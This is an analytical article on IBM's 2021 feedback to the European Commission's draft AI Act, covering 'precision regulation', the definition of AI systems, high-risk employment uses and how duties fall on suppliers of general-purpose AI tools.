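# IBM's 2021 feedback on the European Commission's proposed AI Act

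## The draft AI Act, the feedback round and IBM's "precision regulation"

In the summer of 2021, the American technology company IBM sent the European Commission a five-page response to the proposed Artificial Intelligence Act. The Commission, the European Union's executive arm, had published the proposal on 21 April 2021 as COM(2021) 206. IBM backed the basic design but asked for a narrower definition of AI, finer distinctions among software used in employment, an exemption for suppliers of general-purpose tools, and different rules on standards, enforcement and timing. The EU adopted the law in 2024 and amended it in 2026. The adopted text numbers many articles differently (draft Article 52, for instance, became Article 50), so "draft" before an article number refers to the 2021 proposal.

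### The draft Act

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) presents the law as the world's first legal framework on AI, aimed at the risks of specific uses. The law sets out four levels of risk. The examples below come from Pingen (2021) and panel slides by Greytok, Flamant and colleagues (2021), in *AI Regulation in the US & EU*.

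| Level | Examples | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | Manipulation that causes physical or psychological harm; some social scoring; indiscriminate facial recognition by police | Ban (draft Article 5) |
| High | Credit scoring; assessment of workers and students; critical infrastructure; courts, police and border control; products under EU safety law | Duties on design, data, risk assessment and human oversight |
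| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes, emotion recognition | Disclosure (draft Article 52) |
| Minimal | Spam filters | No new duties; voluntary codes |

Most of the draft Act's requirements apply to high-risk systems. A system can be classed as high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, or because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III. The intended purpose is the use the maker states for the system, so the maker's own description strongly affects which duties apply.

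The Commission borrowed this approach from product safety law. Much of the draft's wording comes from a 2008 EU decision that serves as a template for laws on physical goods. Under such laws, the maker checks the product against the legal requirements before sale, and "market surveillance authorities" in each country look for dangerous products afterwards. This suits a finished object with one manufacturer and one purpose better than it suits software that several firms assemble from parts, and many of IBM's complaints stem from this mismatch.

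The draft Act places duties on two roles, the provider and the user, with most of the high-risk duties falling on the provider. A Council working paper, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), reproduces the Commission's definitions. The "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, in order to put it on the market or into service under its own name. The "user" is an organisation or person using the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. If a software house sells a CV-ranking program to a bank, the software house is the provider, the bank is the user, and the job applicant is neither.

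### The feedback round and IBM's document

Once the Commission has adopted a proposal, anyone can comment on it through the "Have your say" website. The Commission publishes the comments, summarises them and presents the summary to the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, according to the law firm Cooley's *EU's artificial intelligence regulation* (2021). The comments are not binding, but Parliament and the Council can rewrite the text, and they do so on an equal footing, as a Parliament briefing, *Artificial intelligence act*, records. A company that writes to the Commission at this stage is in practice also writing to them. IBM's submission reads as if it were written for them too, with replacement wording for several articles that could be copied into an amendment.

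The deadline moved more than once. Cooley gave it as 22 June 2021, and CEPIS's *Have your say*, a notice from a European federation of computing societies, gave 30 June. The round closed on 6 August with 304 submissions, according to a law-firm notice on JD Supra. Tech Monitor said this was far more than other technology bills had drawn, and named IBM and Huawei among the companies asking for a narrower definition of AI. Other respondents wanted stricter rules. The digital-rights network EDRi wanted to ban remote biometric identification in public spaces for any purpose, and Access Now wanted to ban emotion recognition.

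IBM's text has no date and no named author. Greytok and colleagues, whose panel of 30 September 2021 included two IBM employees, date it "August, 2021" and link to the Commission's page for it, feedback item F2665615. If the month is right, IBM filed in the last six days of the round, but Greytok and colleagues may have used the month in which the round closed.

The document contains little evidence. All eight footnotes lead to IBM's own pages and products, and IBM offers no cost estimates or outside studies. It does propose legal wording and a general approach to regulating AI that it had been promoting for some time.

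### Precision regulation

IBM calls the idea "precision regulation". An early version appears in *"Precision Regulation" and Facial Recognition*, an essay by Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, and Ryan Hagemann of its Policy Lab. They separated three technologies that people tend to lump together: software that detects a face in a picture, software that compares a face with one stored profile (as when a phone unlocks), and software that searches for a face in a database. They opposed banning all three and proposed consent rules, export controls especially for database-search software, and compulsory public reports on police use.

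The general statement followed on 21 January 2020, in *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, which Hagemann wrote with Jean-Marc Leclerc, the Policy Lab's co-director in Brussels. In it IBM asked for five things from companies:

- Appoint a lead official for AI ethics.
- Assess every system's potential for harm, and examine the higher-risk ones in depth, with records that an auditor can check.
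- Disclose the purpose of an AI system to consumers and businesses (source code and trade secrets stay private).
- Be able to explain any conclusion with significant implications for a person.
- Test for bias before sale and again in use.

Each of these would be more or less demanding depending on the risk. A company would estimate that risk from the harm the intended use could cause, how much the system acts without a human, and how heavily the end user relies on it.

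Hagemann and Leclerc also divided responsibility between "providers", who contribute research, tools and programming interfaces, and "owners", who train, control or operate the models in commercial use. The draft Act uses "provider" differently, to mean the firm that puts the finished system on the market. A firm that sells only development tools is a provider in IBM's sense, but in 2021 IBM was anxious that such firms should not count as providers under the Act.

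IBM released the paper the day before its chief executive, Ginni Rometty, led a panel on AI alongside the World Economic Forum in Davos. Brody and Carville (2020), in *The next frontier in tech policy*, described IBM's goal as rules stricter than industry might write alone but milder than governments might impose. Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, told them that if companies refused or waited, governments would eventually react to some incident, and "you will get more of a prescriptive, top-down regulation."

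By 2021 IBM had dropped much of the detail. Its submission mentions the company's own ethics board but does not ask the law to require one, and it uses the Commission's terms instead of the provider/owner distinction. It keeps two ideas: that the law should regulate high-risk uses and not "the AI technology itself", and that whether a use counts as high-risk should depend on the severity and probability of serious harm to people.

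This resembles the Commission's own approach, and IBM presented it that way, but the two differ in who classifies the uses and how finely. In the 2020 paper, each company assesses its own system. In the draft, the legislator does most of the classification in advance by listing uses under broad headings. One of these is employment, where IBM thought the list covered too much. The draft also sets a technological threshold by covering only software that uses a technique listed in Annex I.

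Citing a leaked draft of the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, Brody and Carville reported that the Commission was then considering rules for "high-risk sectors" such as health care and transport. A rule based purely on sector would impose the same duties on a hospital's appointment scheduler as on its diagnostic software, whereas precision regulation would treat the two differently.

IBM's "precision regulation" concerns what the law targets rather than how much law there is, and it is compatible with export controls and outright bans. It therefore differs from light regulation, which Axel Voss, a conservative member of the European Parliament, summed up for Tech Monitor as regulating "as much as necessary, as little as possible". Still, a company can use an argument about targets to get less law overall, and nearly every change IBM requested in 2021 would have reduced somebody's obligations.

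The formula was also widely shared by then. In its submission of 29 July, CIPL (2021), a think tank on information policy, welcomed an approach that covers high-risk uses without regulating the technology or entire sectors. CIPL and IBM use the same words to describe a wish to "foster trust in AI without hindering its responsible development". It is unclear who borrowed from whom, but lawmakers were hearing a shared industry position as much as IBM's own theory.

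### What IBM accepted

IBM supported the bans in draft Article 5 and asked for no changes to them. It said it firmly opposed using facial recognition and other technologies for mass surveillance, racial profiling and violations of basic rights. It pointed to its 2020 decision to stop selling general-purpose facial recognition and analysis software, and said it was the first global company to announce such a step.

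That withdrawal is slightly at odds with precision regulation, because IBM gave up a whole category of product after Montgomery and Hagemann had argued against abandoning a whole category of technology over its worst uses. These positions don't contradict each other, since a company may decline to sell what it thinks the law should allow. But the withdrawal does suggest that a seller of a general-purpose product can find it hard to allow acceptable uses while preventing others.

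IBM's support for draft Article 5 also fell short of its general condemnation of mass surveillance. The draft banned real-time biometric identification only for law enforcement in public places, with exceptions that IBM did not contest. EDRi objected that the ban covered only a small part of what can amount to biometric mass surveillance.

IBM backed the disclosure rules in draft Article 52, arguing that people have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system. In its endorsement, IBM mentioned only systems that interact with people and took no position on deepfakes or emotion recognition, which are in the same tier.

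IBM also praised the Commission for following its High-Level Expert Group on AI when it drafted the high-risk requirements. IBM had contributed to the expert group's work, and *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), a report by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, describes the expert group as dominated by industry. IBM's praise is therefore decent evidence that it could accept the requirements, but weak evidence that they were well judged.

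### The case for regulating uses

Put together from the 2020 paper and the facial recognition essay, the argument has four premises:

1. One technique serves many purposes. Face-matching methods unlock phones and also pick suspects out of a database.
2. How bad the harm could be, and how likely, depends on the purpose, the user and how much people rely on the output.
3. Responsibility should go to whoever has the most control over the harm, and for many harms that is the organisation putting the system to use.
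4. A rule on the technique itself also catches the harmless uses, and society loses their benefits.

If all four hold, legal duties should attach to uses and to the organisations that choose them.

The first and last premises are easy to accept for facial recognition, but the premise about control is harder to defend. Training can leave a model biased or prone to toxic output before any customer decides how to use it, and a customer who never saw the training data may be unable to find or fix the fault. If thousands of firms build on the same model, they all inherit the flaw, and perhaps none of their individual uses looks severe enough to count as high-risk. Corporate Europe Observatory made this point in 2023 against Google, Microsoft and others who wanted general-purpose AI kept out of the Act. According to FAUN.dev's *Report details how Big Tech is leaning on EU not to regulate*, the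 group warned of a "massive hole" in the law that would free the largest developers from dealing with bias and toxicity.

A defender of IBM's view can answer that a flawed model hurts nobody until someone uses it, and that a deployer facing legal duties will demand better models from its supplier. The second point depends on bargaining power, which a small firm buying from a very large one lacks. In IBM's 2020 paper, Hagemann and Leclerc conceded part of the objection, writing that every organisation in the development chain shares some responsibility for fairness and should test before sale. They preferred to secure this through agreed standards and incentives rather than new AI-specific requirements.

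The objection seems right for large models that buyers cannot inspect. It is much weaker for a workspace where customers train models on their own data, which is the sort of product IBM described in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. EU lawmakers eventually kept the use-based tiers and added separate duties for makers of general-purpose AI models.

### Was IBM's position typical of business?

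The best data come from an earlier consultation on the Commission's White Paper, which was open for comment from February to June 2020. In *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023), Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith studied the 1,216 contributions. They excluded those from unidentified respondents, private citizens and bodies outside the EU, which left 505, including 201 from businesses or business associations. Respondents had rated the importance of six mandatory requirements, including data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers used the average of each respondent's six ratings to measure how strict a law that respondent wanted.

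On strictness, businesses scored 4.18, academic institutions 4.54 and NGOs 4.72. The gap was wider on worry about AI, where businesses scored 3.92 and NGOs 4.60. Technology firms did not differ measurably from other businesses on strictness. The gap between businesses and other respondents was larger in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

A score of 4.18 out of 5 is high, and by that measure IBM's acceptance of binding rules in 2021 was ordinary business opinion rather than a special concession. The scores are little help in assessing precision regulation, because the six questions were about how important each requirement was, not which systems it should cover. Tallberg and colleagues are also cautious about generalising beyond the organisations that chose to take part. Their study does not cover the 2021 round, when respondents were commenting on a legal text.

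### The idea since 2021

IBM kept using the label for a while, including in a policy post on "Precision Regulation for Data-Driven Business Models". When Parliament adopted the AI Act on 13 March 2024, IBM (2024) applauded and singled out the risk-based approach. IBM's *Open, Collaborative, Competitive* (2024), a policy agenda for the EU's next five years published that September, does not use the phrase "precision regulation". In it, IBM still asks for risk-based AI rules and "use-case-specific rules", and wants lawmakers to make the AI Act work before adding to it. IBM also makes a newer argument, that services sold to businesses need different treatment from services sold to consumers because contracts already govern the former. This distinction would suit IBM, whose customers are largely businesses.

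In May 2026 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, urged Washington to find a "Goldilocks" middle ground on AI. Punjab Kesari's *IBM CEO* (2026) reports him saying that existing rules in banking, health care and telecoms already address the uses of new technologies, including AI. Like IBM in 2020, he assumed that law should look at uses. But in 2021 IBM concluded from that premise that Europe should have a new law for high-risk AI across all sectors, while Krishna pointed to sector rules that the United States already has.

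## Which software and which uses the law should cover

A law aimed at uses still needs a definition of AI, because software outside the definition isn't covered no matter how people use it. The Commission had to define both AI systems and high-risk uses, and IBM thought both definitions were too broad. IBM proposed new wording for the definition of AI systems but not for the high-risk uses, where it objected only to the employment category.

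### The draft definition

*Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* reproduces draft Article 3(1), under which a program is an AI system if it meets three conditions:

- Its developers used at least one technique from Annex I.
- It can generate outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives".
- Those outputs influence the environments they interact with.

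Annex I sorts the techniques into three groups:

- machine learning, in which software derives patterns from data (this includes deep learning);
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which draw conclusions from rules and facts that specialists have written down;
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (revising a probability as evidence comes in), and search and optimisation methods.

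Much of the definition's breadth comes from the statistics and search group, since companies used regression and optimisation for decades without calling them AI. IBM complained that the definition could cover a lot of software "not traditionally considered as AI technology", giving a GPS system as an example. IBM didn't explain the example, but it fits the definition because a navigation program uses a search method to find the quickest path through a road network, and its recommendation influences where the driver goes.

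It is less clear that the broad definition would have hurt anyone. The provider of a navigation app in the minimal-risk tier would have had no new duties, and IBM acknowledged that the rules apply only when the intended use is risky. The definition matters much more in the high-risk areas, where a simple regression that ranks job applicants would be subject to the same duties as a neural network doing the same job. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a trade association for technology companies, called the definition "too wide" and said that firms would also have to check software that nobody had thought of as AI. It suggested covering only techniques that may pose a high risk because they evolve or because of another feature of how they work.

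Some respondents liked the broad definition. Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), most of whom worked at the University of Cambridge, wrote in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* that this definition and the power to extend Annex I were among the features that would help the law keep up with the technology.

### IBM's predictability test

One of IBM's two proposed changes to draft Article 3(1) appears to replace "set of human-defined objectives" with "intended purpose". This would have helped IBM keep development tools out of the law, because a workspace for building models arguably has no specific purpose until a customer gives it one. It would also have made the definition of an AI system depend on how the maker described the product.

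The other change adds a condition: the outputs must be ones that "cannot be fully predicted by the natural person developing the system". The intuition is easy to share. Someone who writes an ordinary program decides what it will do, while someone who trains a model partly has to find out. But "predicted" could mean at least three things:

- Calculation: the developer could work out the output from the program and its input.
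- Foresight: the developer knows the output before running the program.
- Authorship: the developer chose the rule that turns inputs into outputs.

A payroll program that multiplies hours by a wage and deducts tax is predictable in every sense, but a navigation program is predictable in one sense and not another. Its developer wrote the search procedure and could in principle calculate any route, but nobody can foresee the quickest way from Lisbon to Warsaw in Friday traffic without running the program. If prediction means foresight, the navigation program meets the new condition, even though IBM uses it as an example of software that isn't AI.

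A neural network poses the opposite problem. With its weights fixed and any randomness switched off, it always returns the same output for the same input, so its developer can calculate the result. If that is enough to exclude a program, the law would not cover neural networks, the standard example of modern AI. IBM presumably meant something like authorship, which gives sensible answers for all three programs.

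The hard case is a simple statistical CV ranker. Suppose a developer fits a model to a company's past hiring decisions and gets this formula:

score = 0.5 × years of experience + 2 (for a relevant degree) − 1.5 (for a career gap)

An applicant with six years of experience and a degree scores 5. An otherwise identical applicant with a gap for parental leave scores 3.5. If the company interviews everyone who scores above 4, the second applicant misses the interview because of the gap. The developer can predict every score by hand but did not choose the 1.5-point penalty, which came from the company's own history. On the authorship reading, this is AI. But IBM used the word "predicted", and a company's lawyer could easily argue that a sum of three terms is fully predictable.

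So a harmful but predictable system could well escape the law. The company could strengthen its case further by having an employee type the same three numbers into a program by hand. Clarke and colleagues warned that a company could similarly use an AI system to generate an insight, destroy the model and let its staff apply the insight. They wanted the same requirements to apply in that case, but admitted that it may be very hard to determine how far AI was involved.

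One argument for IBM's test is that predictable software is easier to audit and is covered by discrimination and data protection law anyway, so extra duties on testing and oversight do the most good where nobody knows how a system will behave. This is a decent argument for lighter duties on simple systems but a weaker one for leaving them out of the law, because applicants may be unable to see a formula that its developer understands perfectly.

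The drafting also has problems. Large programs have bugs, so hardly any developer can "fully" predict how one will behave, and a strict reading of that word would bring ordinary software back under the law. The test also depends on what the developer knows, so a firm that studied its model carefully might no longer be covered, while a careless competitor still would be.

### The definition in the AI Act

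Lawmakers narrowed the definition in a different way. In its first partial compromise text, in late 2021, the Council of the EU added a reference to "learning, reasoning or modelling" to keep traditional software out. The adopted Article 3(1) covers a machine-based system that has some degree of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", whether or not it adapts after deployment. The article does not list techniques.

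Recital 12, in the law's explanatory preamble, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". This is close to the authorship reading of IBM's test and better worded, because it depends on where the rules came from rather than on what a developer can foresee. The adopted text refers to "explicit or implicit objectives" instead of IBM's "intended purpose", and the recital adds that the two may differ.

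The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) use a corporate AI assistant to explain the difference between a system's objective and its intended purpose. The assistant's objective is to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose might be to help one department with certain tasks. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

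In them the Commission places all the main kinds of machine learning inside the definition, along with early expert systems for medical diagnosis. It places four kinds of software outside:

- systems that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods;
- basic data processing that follows fixed human-written rules;
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that evaluates positions without having learned from data;
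- simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast.

The table applies the three versions of the definition to the test programs. Several of the answers are judgement calls.

| Program | Draft Act | IBM's wording | AI Act with the 2025 guidelines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation with a fixed search procedure | In | Out, unless prediction means foresight | Probably out, as a classical heuristic |
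| Fixed-rule payroll | Probably out | Out | Out |
| CV ranker using simple regression | In | Unclear | Probably in, but open to argument |
| Neural network | In | In, unless calculation counts as prediction | In |

IBM therefore probably got the result it wanted for GPS, at least for a navigation program that has not learned traffic patterns from data. The guidelines leave some doubt even about such a program, because the Commission also lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make software AI.

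The CV ranker is the more worrying case. The Commission names "linear or logistic regression methods" in its passage on excluded optimisation systems, and suggests that many years of established use may indicate that a system does only basic data processing. A company could argue that this passage excludes its ranker. The law probably does cover the ranker, because it learns from labelled examples how to score people, and the Commission treats such supervised learning as a central case of AI. Recital 12 would seem to exclude the same formula if a person had written it by hand. The adopted law therefore still has the gap found in IBM's test, though it is smaller.

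The guidelines come closest to IBM's wording in a passage on autonomy, where the Commission says that a system has some independence if it can generate an output that a human has not "explicitly and exactly specified". This condition is easy to meet, and the definition relies almost entirely on the requirement of inference to exclude ordinary software.

### Did the draft make all HR software high-risk?

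IBM wrote that using AI in employment "does not per se qualify an application as high-risk". It objected to "the classification of all HR applications as high-risk", which it thought would stifle innovation and hinder better HR processes for workers and employers. It asked the Commission to separate HR applications by use case.

Draft Annex III did not classify all HR applications as high-risk. Point 4 listed particular uses, as the comparison with the adopted text shows.

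| Use | Draft Act, Annex III point 4 | AI Act, Annex III point 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring in general | "recruitment or selection of natural persons" | The same |
| Advertising | "advertising vacancies" | "to place targeted job advertisements" |
| Applications | "screening or filtering applications" | "to analyse and filter job applications" |
| Candidates | "evaluating candidates in the course of interviews or tests" | "to evaluate candidates" |
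| Terms of work | Not listed | Decisions "affecting terms of work-related relationships" |
| Promotion and dismissal | "making decisions on promotion and termination" | Decisions affecting promotion or termination |
| Tasks | "task allocation" | Allocation "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics" |
| Monitoring | "monitoring and evaluating performance and behavior" | "to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" |

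Nothing in the draft column covers a desk-booking tool, a payroll program or a chatbot that answers questions about holiday rules, so IBM's claim was wrong as stated. IBM had better grounds to object to the draft's broad wording and its lack of an exemption for systems that play a trivial part in a sensitive process. The draft introduced its hiring examples with "notably", so they only illustrated the broad category of recruitment software, which arguably includes software that merely books interview slots. The draft also left "task allocation" unqualified.

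IBM did not make this more precise argument. It asked the Commission to narrow only one high-risk category, employment, and did not explain why it chose that one. It did not list the HR uses it wanted exempted, and its only criterion was the "actual risks they pose to fundamental rights". This is odd, since IBM wrote replacement text for several articles, and it left lawmakers with little wording to adopt.

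DIGITALEUROPE agreed that the high-risk list should be more concrete, so that it would not cover trivial uses. But its example came from critical infrastructure, where it feared the wording might include AI-supported office management, and it did not raise employment.

Labour lawyers and academics, by contrast, wanted the law to go further. Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI* (2021), a post on a labour-law blog, supported high-risk status for AI at work but found the proposal "far from being sufficient to protect workers adequately". Clarke and colleagues thought the whole high-risk list was too narrow. Draft Article 7 let the Commission add uses only within the eight areas already in Annex III, and they wanted to remove that limit. They gave the example of a digital assistant whose financial, legal or medical advice could do serious damage without falling under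 any of the eight. They also wanted the Commission to be able to add systems that threaten society broadly, even if the effect on any one person is negligible.

Lawmakers could have reconciled these positions by exempting interview schedulers, as IBM's approach implies, and also letting the Commission add new areas. In the end, they exempted minor functions but kept the limit to the eight areas.

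### The exemption for minor functions

Article 6(3) of the AI Act lets a provider treat a system as not high-risk, even though its use appears in Annex III, if the system does at least one of these things:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a human has already completed;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
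- performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The exemption covers every area in Annex III, well beyond the one category IBM complained about. But a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's personal aspects, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. This greatly limits the exemption in employment, because most software that scores applicants or workers profiles them.

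The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) show how this might work. They were due by 2 February 2026 (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026), but the Commission published them only on 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission later extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines still appeared to be in draft in early December. Like the guidelines on the definition, they will not bind the courts. Companies have some time to adjust, since the employment rules now apply only from December 2027.

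The table sets the Commission's examples beside the likely result under the 2021 text.

| System | Draft Act | AI Act, on the Commission's draft reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranks or filters CVs | High-risk | High-risk |
| Organises CVs into a searchable database | Arguably high-risk | Exempt |
| Schedules interviews | Arguably high-risk | Exempt |
| Allocates shifts by punctuality, ratings and refused shifts | High-risk | High-risk |
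| Allocates tasks by workers' stated availability | High-risk | Outside point 4 |
| Closes a worker's platform account over low ratings | High-risk | High-risk |
| Reminds a manager that a fixed-term contract is about to lapse | Arguably high-risk | Exempt |

IBM had asked for roughly this use-by-use sorting. The Commission notes in a footnote that not all AI systems used in recruitment or in the workplace are high-risk.

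Some of the distinctions are very fine. A program that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications chosen by a recruiter is exempt. If the program chooses the qualifications itself, it is high-risk, because it influences who can get the job. A program may also use anonymised data to look for inconsistencies in past hiring decisions, but it loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

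The Commission closes several loopholes. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself exempt a CV ranker. A provider also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a hiring product into harmless-looking modules if their combined output materially influences the decision, and the Commission applies the same principle to AI agents that work together. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's marketing promotes them. The law firm McCann FitzGerald concludes in its *Employment Spotlight* that the Commission reads the employment category broadly. That seems right for tools used to judge people, but less so for scheduling and record-keeping.

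The provider decides whether its own system qualifies for the exemption, supervised by national authorities. Firms could therefore play down AI's part in their decisions, which worried Clarke and colleagues. The Commission addresses this by interpreting the exemption narrowly. For example, a system that produces a specific recommendation about a case does not count as merely preparatory.

Shift allocation is harder to classify than it appears in the table. The Commission treats stated availability as an objective criterion, provided such criteria do not stand in for nationality or ethnicity. But a parent who cannot work evenings will be offered fewer evening shifts and may earn less. Classifying systems by the data they use is a workable way to separate logistics from judgements about people, though it will miss some harm of this kind.

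Another of the Commission's examples raises the problem of predictable systems again. An online tutoring platform combines student ratings, lesson completion and punctuality into a score. If a tutor's score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks in a row, the platform suspends the account for a month, and if low ratings persist, it closes the account permanently. The Commission counts this as termination and therefore as high-risk. Under its chapter on general principles, however, software must first meet the definition of an AI system. If the platform's staff wrote the scoring formula and set the threshold themselves, the software might not meet that definition, and the tutor would lose the job without any of the AI Act's high-risk protections.

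## Who must comply when a system is built from general-purpose tools

Even when the law clearly covers a hiring system, it can be hard to tell which firm must comply, because several firms may each have built part of it. This uncertainty was IBM's main commercial worry in 2021. IBM told the Commission that many of its products are general-purpose tools and programming interfaces, which customers in various industries use to train AI systems on their own data. If the toolmaker counted as the provider, IBM could have to produce risk assessments and technical documentation for systems it had never seen.

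IBM also pointed out how much the arrangements vary. Either the company that uses a system or the developer that sells it may decide its purpose. One firm may build the whole system, or an integrator may combine tools from several vendors. If new training data changes the system's behaviour a lot, it may make more sense for the later user to test for bias than for the original developer to do so.

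### Tools and systems

IBM proposed separating AI tools from AI systems. A tool is a building block for applications whose purpose the customer decides. IBM argued that a product whose objective is "assisting in the development of user-designed AI systems" should fall outside the definition of an AI system, even if it uses a technique from Annex I and its outputs influence the environment. Its example was Watson Studio, a workspace that includes collaboration software and open-source tools for data science.

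The distinction is harder to apply to a pre-trained model, which has already learned a good deal before any customer sees it. Even Watson Studio does not fit the distinction neatly, since IBM noted that some of its tools deploy models and manage their robustness and fairness automatically. If such a tool wrongly passed a biased hiring model as fair, the error would come from the tool, even though the customer had chosen the use.

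IBM wanted draft Article 3(1) to expressly exclude general-purpose tools, but proposed no wording for the exclusion. However, it suggested new text on suppliers for draft Article 28.

### Draft Article 28 and Recital 60

Draft Article 28 sets out when a firm other than the original developer counts as the provider. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a compromise text of 29 November, reproduces it. A distributor, importer, user or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of these things:

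- sells the system or puts it into service under its own name or trademark;
- changes the intended purpose of a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service;
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system.

If another firm changes a system's purpose or modifies it, the original provider no longer counts as the provider and does not have to answer for the altered product.

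The rules on changed purposes and modifications apply only to systems that are already high-risk, so they do not cover a customer who takes a harmless model and trains it to rank job applicants. That customer is probably a provider anyway, since it has developed a high-risk system and put it into service. But readers have to infer this from the definition, so IBM's request for more explicit wording was reasonable.

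Recital 60, reproduced by EU Monitor, says that "relevant third parties" "should cooperate, as appropriate" with providers and users to help them comply, and with the authorities. These third parties are notably those that supply software, tools, components, pre-trained models, data or network services. Recitals create no duties of their own, so this was closer to an expectation than an obligation. Clifford Chance's *The future of AI regulation in Europe and its global impact* (2021) adds that the draft did not appear to define "third party", leaving Recital 60 as the main clue to its meaning.

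### IBM's two amendments

IBM's first proposed amendment, to draft Article 28(1)(a), would have made a user or third party the provider if it markets a high-risk system or puts one into service, including by training or modifying an existing AI system so that it becomes high-risk. This would have filled the gap for the customer with the harmless model. The wording has a small flaw, because it refers to an existing "AI system" and IBM maintained that its tools were not AI systems. The clause probably still covers customers who build on those tools, since "including" makes training or modifying an existing AI system only one example.

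The other amendment was a new draft Article 28(3) to exempt suppliers. IBM copied the list of suppliers from Recital 60 almost word for word, but replaced the statement that they "should cooperate, as appropriate" with one that they "should not be considered providers for the purposes of this Regulation". IBM did accept in its commentary that toolmakers need to support their customers, and it did not ask the Commission to delete Recital 60. However, the exemption would have been binding, unlike the recital's expectation of cooperation.

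The exemption is also too broad. The draft defines an AI system as a kind of software, so a firm that sells a finished CV-ranking system is "involved in the sale and the supply of software". IBM presumably meant to exempt only firms that supply parts to someone else, but that reading depends on the undefined term "third parties". The exemption is also hard to reconcile with IBM's other amendment, which makes some third parties providers. A better amendment would exempt suppliers only for systems that other firms build, and would put the duty to cooperate in the same article.

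### Three firms and one hiring system

Suppose a vendor sells a pre-trained language model. An integrator trains it further on past hiring decisions and sells the result under its own name as a tool that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. An employer uses the tool to draw up shortlists. This use is high-risk in every version of the law.

| Party | Draft Act | IBM's version | AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
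| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor | No high-risk duties; Recital 60 expects cooperation | Expressly not a provider; cooperation only in Recital 60 | Must agree in writing what information and help it will give; must also document a general-purpose AI model |
| Integrator | Provider, with the main duties | Provider | Provider |
| Employer | User: follows instructions, monitors the system, keeps logs | User | Deployer, with similar duties and human oversight |
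| Employer that substantially modifies the tool | Provider in place of the integrator | Provider in place of the integrator | Provider; the integrator must cooperate |

Now suppose that three things go wrong.

| Fault | Who has the information | Who can fix it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model underrates CVs by non-native speakers, because the vendor's training text included few of them | The integrator can find the pattern by testing; the vendor knows the training data | The vendor, by retraining; the integrator can only adjust scores or change models |
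| The tool penalises career gaps, which it learned from past hiring decisions | The integrator | The integrator |
| The employer uses the tool to shortlist managers | The employer | The employer |

With the career gaps, the integrator has the duty, the information and the means of repair, so the law works well in all three versions. The employer's misuse is also a simple case. Under the draft, the employer has arguably changed the intended purpose of a high-risk system, which would make it the provider, with all a provider's duties. This may surprise the employer.

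The language fault is different because the integrator has the legal duty, but only the vendor, which has the training data, can properly repair the model. Under the draft and IBM's version, the integrator would depend on its contract or the vendor's goodwill for help. The final AI Act gives it a better claim to information and help, but it still has to answer for the whole hiring system.

### Does choosing the use mean controlling the risk?

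IBM's argument assumes, like precision regulation itself, that whoever chooses how a system is used controls the risk. Other companies later made the argument more forcefully. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft wrote to the Czech Presidency of the Council in 2022 that nobody could meet the high-risk requirements for a general-purpose tool without knowing its purpose. Google told the Commission that some of these requirements would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice".

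This is a good argument against giving the vendor the full set of high-risk duties. A vendor that doesn't know where its model will be used cannot test it on the relevant job applicants or design human oversight for the office using it. But the companies' argument does not rule out narrower duties, such as disclosing which languages the training data covers or testing for common kinds of bias, because the vendor can do these without knowing the model's purpose.

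Trade groups also disagreed about whether small firms should oppose rules for general-purpose AI. Sebastiano Toffaletti of the European Digital SME Alliance told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies had asked some of its members to sign a letter against such rules. The alliance advised them not to, because it saw no benefit for small firms. The letter came from BSA, a software trade group that Microsoft founded, which argued that the rules would burden small developers as well as large ones. Allied for Startups, whose sponsors include Google and Microsoft, signed the letter and said that the rules would cover many European start-ups.

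An exemption for model makers spares some start-ups from having to comply. But far more small firms will buy a model than train one from scratch, so the exemption probably costs small firms more than it saves them.

DIGITALEUROPE wanted companies to be free to divide responsibilities by contract. Belgium had warned in 2021, in comments collected in the Council working paper *Artificial intelligence act*, that contracts could end up transferring all the responsibility to the user. A small buyer has little bargaining power to prevent this.

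### The Council's exemption and its reversal

IBM got much of what it wanted within about four months. The Council of the European Union added Article 52a to its November 2021 text. Under that article, selling or using a general-purpose AI system would not by itself bring the system under the law. Anyone who used such a system for a regulated purpose, or built it into a regulated system, would become the provider. The matching recital kept the expectation that suppliers cooperate.

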